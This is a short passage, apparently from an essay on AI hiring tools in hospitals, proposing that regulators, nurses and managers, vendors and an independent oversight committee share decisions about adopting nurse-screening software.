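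No single group knows both the ward and the software, so it makes sense to divide the decision. Regulators could set minimum rules on data, human review and the right to ask for a person. Within those rules, nurses and their managers could use a job analysis to decide what to assess, and the vendor could provide evidence that the software's scores measure those things. Song and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up committees to oversee AI in hiring. The committee would need the power to reject the software if the evidence was poor, and at least one member who does not report to the managers who want to buy it.
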